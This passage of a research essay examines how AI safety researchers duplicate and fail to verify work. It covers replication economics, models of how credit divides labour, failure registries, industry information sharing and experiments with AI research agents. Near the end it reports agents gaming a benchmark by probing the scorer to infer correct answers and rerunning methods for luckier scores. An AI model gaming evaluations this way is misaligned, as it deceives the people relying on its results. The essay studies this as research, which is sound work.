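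Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on independent verification. The scores averaged 0.75 for human feedback, 1 for interpretability and 1 for robustness, and only the red-teaming papers scored zero, although Navaie described the scores as near zero. Papers could earn credit for releasing materials designed for outsiders to check, so the scores don't show that anyone had done the checking, but they suggest that outsiders could check many of these results if somebody paid them to.

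A low rate of checking is a problem only if the unchecked claims matter. Navaie proposes matching the amount of checking to how a claim will be used. Exploratory work would need little more than clear labels on its conjectures. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure would need an independent replication or a serious outside attempt to break it. Claims used to justify releasing a model would have to meet every requirement.

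To pay for this, Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. If the 600 researchers in the headcount spent that share of their time on such work, they could run 120 to 240 three-month checks a year. That would cover about a tenth to a fifth of the roughly 1,300 safety papers that Silva counted at ten conferences in 2025, probably more than enough to check the claims people rely on.

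AI systems may greatly reduce the work of checking results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an AI agent that replicated claims from a number of papers. It also failed to replicate several results that its developers were confident were rigorous and honestly reported. The developers were not entirely independent judges, since they or people they knew had written some of the papers. Still, they don't treat any of Faraday's failures as evidence of a fundamental problem with the original research. For now, a failure by such an agent, like a failure by a weak team, is best treated as limited evidence against the original result.

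### How does credit spread researchers across approaches?

Philosophers of science have asked more broadly how a community should divide its people among rival approaches to the same problem. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist a better chance, so every chemist uses it. They all fail if only model-building can solve the problem.

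In one version of the model, n people working on a method have this chance of solving the problem:

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's highest possible chance of success, however many people use it, and k is how quickly the chance approaches p as more people use the method. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the methods can succeed.

Suppose 20 chemists are trying to find a molecule's structure by crystallography or model-building, and at most one of the methods can succeed. The chance that n chemists succeed with a method is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is 60 per cent for crystallography and 30 per cent for model-building, and k is 0.5 for both. If all 20 choose crystallography, they have a 60 per cent chance of finding the structure. The best division is 11 on crystallography and 9 on model-building, which raises the chance to 89 per cent. The 20th chemist on crystallography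 adds about 0.002 percentage points, but would add almost 12 as the first model-builder.

Nobody has to assign the chemists to methods. If they want a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, some will leave the crowded method for the neglected one. With these numbers, they settle at 14 and 6, which gives an 88 per cent chance of discovery, almost as high as a perfect planner could achieve.

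This fails if a method shows no promise until enough people work on it, because nobody gains by switching alone. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. In AI safety, a single fellow may be unable to give an unfashionable approach a fair trial, but a company team or a five-person nonprofit could.

Michael Strevens extended the argument to the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) argues that the rule allocates effort efficiently when any success after the first brings society little extra benefit. For example, a second proof of the same theorem is usually worth much less than the first.

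Romero objects that the first result is worth this much only if it is correct. Journals award priority when they publish a paper, and referees don't repeat the experiments. One large project replicated only about 39 per cent of the psychology findings it tested. The biotechnology company Amgen replicated 11 per cent of 53 landmark cancer papers, and other scientists had cited the papers it couldn't replicate about as often as the ones it could. The priority rule may spread people across new projects efficiently and still leave too few to check the results.

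The objection applies to much of AI safety. In Kitcher's example, chemists can recognise the right structure once somebody finds it. There is no such test for a claim that a monitor will catch sabotage, so a second group's confirmation can be worth a lot.

Coming second is rewarded better than the priority rule implies. In the races Hill and Stein studied, the second team's paper was only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). But those teams were racing for a new result, and someone who sets out to repeat a published one can probably expect much less credit.

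### Can sharing results make a field give up too early?

If groups report failures quickly, a misleading failure will also spread quickly. In 2007 and 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations in which communities that shared less were more likely to reach the right answer.

In one hypothetical case, six doctors choose between an old drug that works 50 per cent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time. They know the old drug's success rate but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug they currently think is better, then updates this belief using the results they can see. In one version, all six doctors see all the results. In another, they form a ring, and each sees only their own results and those of two neighbours.

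With such a small difference, the new drug will cure fewer than 500 patients in about 46 per cent of batches and so look worse than the old one. If everyone sees a run of bad batches, all six may go back to the old drug and stop collecting the data that could correct their mistake. In a ring, bad results spread more slowly, so somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug long enough to show that it is better.

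*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) re-ran the simulations under a much wider range of conditions. Sharing less had a noticeable advantage only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the options. With six doctors, the advantage shrank to about 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and effectively disappeared at 53 per cent. That makes sense, since a drug that works 53 per cent of the time looks worse than the old one in only about 3 per cent of batches.

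Researchers also took much longer to reach an answer when communication was slow. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the ring reached the right answer every time, compared with 99.1 per cent when everyone shared everything. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for full sharing.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less is poor advice for real communities, which can't know beforehand whether they are in the narrow range where it helps. In their models, another remedy always worked better, such as collecting more data or having researchers test an option they currently think is worse. They still accept Zollman's broader point that a community benefits from some disagreement before it settles on an answer. *Better than Best* reports related simulations in which groups whose members switched to any better solution they knew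 of could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

Zollman's main historical example of harm from sharing too much was the ulcer research. On the usual account, Palmer's study was so widely read that scientists abandoned the bacterial hypothesis for three decades. Radomski and colleagues searched the English-language literature from the decade before the study and concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the hypothesis already. By then most were interested in acid, stress and surgery, and earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example.

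AI safety does have some of the features that make the problem worse. Subfields are small, and one or two early experiments may be all the evidence on a new technique, so a field could plausibly abandon a good idea after one prominent failure. To prevent this, it would be better to publish the failure and have somebody deliberately keep working on the idea than to keep the failure private, which would also hide the details that show whether the test was fair. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, one of the few geologists who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to show that it was impossible.

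### Should a safety team run the repeat?

For a method that failed, a repeat is worth running if this inequality holds:

(chance the method works) × (chance this team would get it working) × (value of a success) > cost of the repeat

To estimate the value of repeating a reported success, the team should multiply the chance that the published claim is wrong by the chance that a repeat would reveal the error, and by what others would lose by relying on the claim.

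Suppose a paper claims that a new kind of probe detects lies. In the earlier model of publication bias, one positive result raised a reader's confidence from 50 to 92 per cent, leaving about an 8 per cent chance that the claim is false. If four groups each plan to spend six researcher-months building on the probe, even a perfect check would save only 1.8 researcher-months on average, less than the three it would take. The groups would need to be planning at least 39 researcher-months of work in total for the check to save as much time as it takes.

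Doubts about the first experiment change this quickly. If the original team compared its probe with a weak baseline, so that a useless probe had a 25 per cent chance of looking good instead of 5 per cent, the chance that the claim is false rises to 29 per cent. The same check would then save seven researcher-months and be well worth running. High stakes can also justify the check. If a company plans to rely on the probe as a main safeguard for a released model, the relevant loss is the harm that an undetected failure could do, and reducing it easily justifies three researcher-months of work.

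The repeat also has to be good enough to change people's minds. If it would miss a real effect 40 per cent of the time, a negative result would lower confidence in the probe only from 92 to 83 per cent, and the four groups would sensibly carry on. If it would miss a real effect only 5 per cent of the time, a negative result would lower confidence to 39 per cent.

Repeating an experiment with a different model or method adds information, because the new team is less likely to share the first team's mistakes. But if the new version gives a different result, readers won't know whether the original result was wrong or just doesn't hold for the new model or method. A sensible compromise is to reproduce a small part of the original experiment first and then change one thing at a time.

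Most of these choices require the team to know about the first attempt. In the shared-tool example, a team that knows which tool failed can choose another and add 0.21 to the chance of success. A team that doesn't know adds about 0.14 on average if it has an 80 per cent chance of picking the same tool. Unplanned repeats can still be useful, as the inoculation prompting groups' results on mixed data showed.

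A team that hears about another group's attempt while it is still under way must also decide whether to wait. If the first team is strong and the method has an even chance of working, the first team will succeed 40 per cent of the time, and a second attempt to get the method working will then be unnecessary. If the second attempt would take three researcher-months, waiting saves an average of 1.2 researcher-months. Starting immediately makes sense if a delay of a few months would do more harm than spending that extra time, for example because a company has to choose its safeguards before a release.

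## What has been tried to reduce wasteful repetition, and did it work?

A group needs to know what others have tried before it can sensibly choose whether to repeat an experiment, wait for someone else's result or move on. Researchers and companies have tried to spread that knowledge through informal notes, maps of the field, venues for negative results and private agreements. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these reduces repetition among safety groups. The evidence instead comes from individual cases, other sciences and, since 2026, experiments with teams of AI agents.

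### Research notes

A research note is quicker to write than a paper because readers don't expect the work to be finished. Anthropic's interpretability team regularly posts such notes, and Google DeepMind's team copied the format in 2024. DeepMind's first update collected early steps, small investigations, replications and negative results that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". In March 2025 the team reported its negative results on sparse autoencoders in another update.

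Some of the failures in the first update would probably have gone unpublished otherwise. The team had wanted to test sparse autoencoders on artificial models simple enough for researchers to know the right answer. It struggled to build one kind of model, and another turned out to be too simple for the team to learn much about language models from it.

The same update describes how one group's notes affected another group's work. Some features of a sparse autoencoder go "dead" during training and never activate. The usual remedy, resampling, restarts them with new values. In a January update, Anthropic's team had suggested "ghost grads", an extra training term that provides a training signal for dead features. DeepMind's team tried this and found it did worse than resampling. Multiplying the term by the proportion of dead features made it competitive, but the team saw no strong reason to switch.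 The team also tried several ideas from Anthropic's February update and adopted only one, a changed setting in the training algorithm.

A competitor tested an informal suggestion and published the disappointing result the same year, so others considering ghost grads could skip the trial or start from the improved version. This is only one exchange, between two teams that already read each other's work closely. OpenAI's alignment blog has a similar purpose, but there seems to be no public example of another group dropping a project because of it.

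The main objection to notes is that they are less reliable than papers, so a hasty report of failure could put people off a good method. DeepMind's team expected some of its findings to be wrong and tried to state its confidence in each one, along with the evidence. That seems an adequate answer if readers pay attention to those details. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which calls for more outlets for quick, uncertain results, also mentions the risk that future models could train on public descriptions of AI misbehaviour and learn to behave that way. It describes this risk as unlikely to outweigh the benefits of publishing.

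### Maps of who is working on what

Arb Research publishes an annual review of AI safety research, with a searchable website and a spreadsheet, partly to help new researchers see their options and find the right people to ask. The 2025 edition organises about 800 links by research topic and names some of the people working on each topic. Arb spent about two hours on each entry and calls the review shallow.

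A yearly map can help newcomers avoid repeating finished work, but it can't do much about concurrent discovery. The entry on inoculation prompting names Daniel Tan alongside Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, so someone starting on the technique in 2026 could find members of both original groups in a minute. But the entry came too late for those groups, which needed to know about each other in the summer of 2025. If projects finish at random times of the year, they wait six months on average for the next annual edition, on top of the months they took to complete.

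Maps of the field also miss most of what people keep private. Arb tries to include early and hard-to-describe work but says it mostly fails to do so. An entry can still lead a reader to someone who knows what has failed, but only if the reader emails that person and gets a reply.

### Venues for failures, and pre-registration

Machine learning conferences have tried rewarding work they normally overlook. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, list workshops on pre-registration at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, and a Reproducibility Challenge that has run since 2018. They describe these as small and say they drew few submissions compared with the main conferences. Another NeurIPS workshop, on the science of deep learning, ran a challenge for work that debunks common beliefs about the field. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want more funding for workshops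 like these, to give people a reason to write up negative results.

A venue can publish negative results only if researchers submit them. Lee cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. If safety researchers behave the same way, even a workshop that accepted every negative result submitted to it would miss most of the negative results in the field.

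Pre-registration tackles unshared negative results by recording the plan for an experiment before anyone knows the result. The strongest version is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and guarantees publication whatever the result. Lee cites a comparison in psychology, where 96 per cent of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports.

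If Registered Reports and standard papers tested equally promising ideas, and selective publication explained the whole gap between their results, negative results would be only about a thirtieth as likely as positive ones to appear in standard papers, far below the one-fifth threshold in the model by Nissen and colleagues. The true ratio in psychology is probably higher than a thirtieth, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for claims they doubt, and because flexible analysis can turn a negative result into a positive one without anybody hiding a study. Even so, the evidence that Registered Reports get more negative results published is stronger than the evidence for any other measure described here.

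The objection to pre-registration is that it slows people down. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said it could add stress and lengthen projects, but on balance recommended it. They also write that, as of 2025, AI conferences and journals did not require it. Weeks of review make little sense for an experiment that takes an afternoon, but are easier to justify for a large test of a method that many groups already use, because that is where a negative result would matter most and the team might be most tempted to keep adjusting the comparison.

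### A registry for safety experiments

Aaron Scher considered bringing these ideas to AI safety in the forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, written around the time of the fourth MATS cohort. In his proposal, researchers would register their plans before running an experiment, and a journal linked to the registry would welcome negative and neutral results. Ideally, the journal would guarantee publication to anyone who had registered.

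Scher expected a registry to help people avoid repeating others' work. It could also make AI systems' behaviour easier to forecast. Forecasting may require combining evidence from thousands of small experiments, too many for a person to read but perhaps not for an automated researcher.

The post discussed the drawbacks at greater length. The quality of entries would be hard to check, and companies would leave out their private work. Writing up a failure might take more effort than it was worth, especially if the researchers who mattered did not respect the journal. The registry would also be of little use unless many researchers joined, which gives each of them a reason to wait for the others.

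Including dangerous research in the registry would draw attention to it, but leaving it out could create an obvious gap, and a newcomer might work out what belonged there. Scher did not find this argument entirely convincing, because it implies that any clear picture of the field is harmful. A narrower version is harder to dismiss, because researchers must be free to withhold a dangerous result, but registering an experiment and then publishing nothing may reveal something about the result.

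Scher was also unsure whether a registry would make research more varied. It could keep people from all starting with the same bad idea, but they might also copy or follow up on what they saw there and end up working on the same few topics.

Scher concluded that a registry did not seem like a very good idea, given its costs and chances of success. Respected researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. Both measures are cheaper than a registry and might bring some of the same benefits.

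The grants look like good value if, as estimated earlier, a two-week note about a popular idea saves other groups about six times as long. A funder would break even if only one note in six saved that much time and the other five saved none. The funder would have trouble telling which failures other people were likely to repeat, since applicants would have a strong incentive to say theirs were among them.

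Some of Scher's objections are weaker now that language models can read every entry and could do a first check of whether an experiment's code matches its description. But the models can't make companies take part, and a registry without company work would miss many of the failures that outsiders can't otherwise learn about.

### What companies share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers:

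- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison their training data
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- worrying capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

The list doesn't mention failed research. *On closed-door AI safety research* noted that it also doesn't seem to include ways of dealing with dangerous capabilities, such as alignment techniques. Two companies could therefore warn each other about the same autonomous behaviour, then separately spend months on the same unsuccessful remedy. The post also said it was unclear how binding the agreement was, but described the agreement as a step in the right direction.

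The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The last category suggests that members share some solutions as well as problems. But the report gives no figures for how much they shared and no example of work that a company avoided as a result. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's page about the scheme, still listed the same three categories after an update in May 2026.

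A broad reading of the first category might include training errors, such as those at Anthropic and OpenAI that exposed models' reasoning to graders. But all the examples concern attacks, and there is no public evidence that either company used the Forum to warn the other. If such errors clearly counted, a company that found one could tell its competitors within days, without first preparing a public report.

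The obvious objection to the Frontier Model Forum's original scheme is that it shared information only among members, which left out the nonprofits, universities and fellowship programmes that do much of the field's research. The Forum argues that some material is too dangerous to publish. This is reasonable for a working jailbreak but does not apply to most failed safety methods. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build advanced models. In a May 2026 brief, it also argued that companies need clearer frameworks and protections to share responsibly (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

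In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the results. A second company's tests can reveal problems that the developer's own tests miss, so the exchange was closer to an outside check than to duplicated effort. The exchange didn't require either company to disclose its abandoned projects.

Cooperation widened in 2026. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Coordination between rivals often raises concerns about competition law, but Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an exemption, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. Kitson also described a Senate proposal for an exemption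 that would cover only data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage.

According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies also plan a joint standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. A standards body could require members to run a particular check on their training, which might stop them from repeating each other's errors. Nothing reported so far suggests that it would collect failed research.

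### Can language models make failures worth recording?

Lee argues for publishing failures partly because language models can search them easily and partly because they are useful as training data. Lee cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions about other reactions. A model trained mostly on successes may overestimate how often experiments work.

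Lee proposes testing whether giving language models reports of related failures improves their predictions of whether clinical trials will succeed, but has not run the test. The models would estimate the chance of success for each of 200 to 500 completed trials, first using only what was known when the trial began, then with the failure reports added. Lee expects failures labelled by cause to help more than unsorted ones, and warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reporting.

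Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, is more worried about what happens if AI systems start doing research before anyone fixes the record. The paper defines a "null result gap":

gap = share of published claims presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

If psychology papers present 92 per cent of their claims as successful and 36 per cent replicate, the gap is 56 percentage points. Chauhan argues that an AI research system can widen this gap at three stages. Its search finds mostly positive papers, its summary makes mixed evidence sound clearer than it is, and its automated reviewer is biased towards confident, novel claims. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together amplify the bias about 2.2 times.

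The numbers are rough estimates based on related studies, and nobody has measured them in a working AI research system. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.2 gives 1.22, although a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan calls the result an index, not a probability, but it is unclear what an index of 1.22 would mean in practice. The qualitative argument is more persuasive. A system can't account for a failure that nobody recorded, and it can propose known dead ends much faster than experts can reject them.

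Chauhan calls this "confident rediscovery". One example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. A large replication found little support for it, but a system that read only the earlier papers could still propose a research programme based on it. Similarly, such a system could have recommended sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful prompts in mid-2024.

Chauhan's remedies include databases of null results and disclosure of what AI research systems train on. Lee's searches will be useful only if somebody first creates the records that Chauhan says are missing.

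### What happened when AI agents shared their results

AI agents can keep those records automatically. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and run experiments in an isolated environment. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use.

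The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

score = (trained model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. A method that got the strong model to 70 per cent would then score 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

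The result didn't carry over well to Anthropic's real training system. When the team tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated, for example by submitting slightly different predictions and using the changes in score to work out the correct answers.

When the agents chose their own topics, they soon converged on a few, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. A second team, whose members each started from a different research direction, kept its work more varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score. There was only one team of each kind, but the comparison suggests a shared forum may not be enough to stop agents from trying similar things.

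How agents searched the findings also seemed to matter. In early trials, they did best when each had a full local copy to browse. They did worse with a keyword search or a remote search tool, because they could find only what they already knew to look for. Wen and colleagues did not test this at full scale. If it holds for people too, a registry of failures should let users download and read everything instead of offering only a search box.

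*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested the value of sharing more directly than earlier work had. It set teams of five agents to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Four other agents first surveyed earlier research for them. Each agent on a team then repeatedly proposed a training method, tested it on a small model and posted the result to a forum. A leaderboard ranked all the methods, so each agent could see which had done badly and which had worked.

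The agents also used a form of pre-registration. Before each test, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method and the reasoning behind it, and the system locked the text until the result was in. Having agents write these papers removes much of the extra work that makes pre-registration unpopular with people.

For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

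Chen and colleagues removed some parts of the system and reran the sycophancy project to see which parts mattered. The score is based on the best of the first 150 methods. It is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that this method closed.

| What the agents could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Forum, survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, but no forum | 17.1% |
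| Forum and survey, but no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

The score fell by about six points without the forum but rose by about six points without internet access, which is hard to explain except by chance. Each score comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup varied by more than these changes, so Chen and colleagues call the results suggestive. The test also can't isolate the value of sharing failures, because removing the forum hid the successes too.

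Agents that share everything can still repeat themselves. In work on sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' proposed methods followed the same basic approach from a 2023 paper. Their best method for reducing deception used the same central idea as the best human one, training the model to answer the same way with or without pressure. Chen and colleagues found no link between how varied a team's ideas were and how well it did, and giving five agents different human-written starting ideas did not help. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that separate starting directions helped. The survey that every agent read first may have pointed them all to the same literature, or one of the two findings may be a fluke.

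Some of the agents' repetition was cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. Readers can see these reruns in a log that keeps every attempt, but not in a paper that reports only the best run.

Wen and colleagues suggest that such logs could save the next researcher from repeating the same failures. For now, the benefit is mostly within the company. They released the test environment, datasets and baselines, but their announcement doesn't mention releasing the logs. A company might hesitate to publish a full record of what its agents tried, for the same commercial reasons that make it cautious about publishing its staff's work.

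AI agents at least make it possible to measure the value of sharing failures. Researchers could give some teams of agents a forum with every result and others a forum that hides the failures, then compare the teams' scores and how often they repeat an unsuccessful idea. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of eight points, about 26 runs of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the six points in the table. With five agents working for 48 hours in each run, the experiment would cost about $50,000 in model fees at Chen and colleagues' estimate of $4 per agent-hour, plus the computing needed to train the small models.
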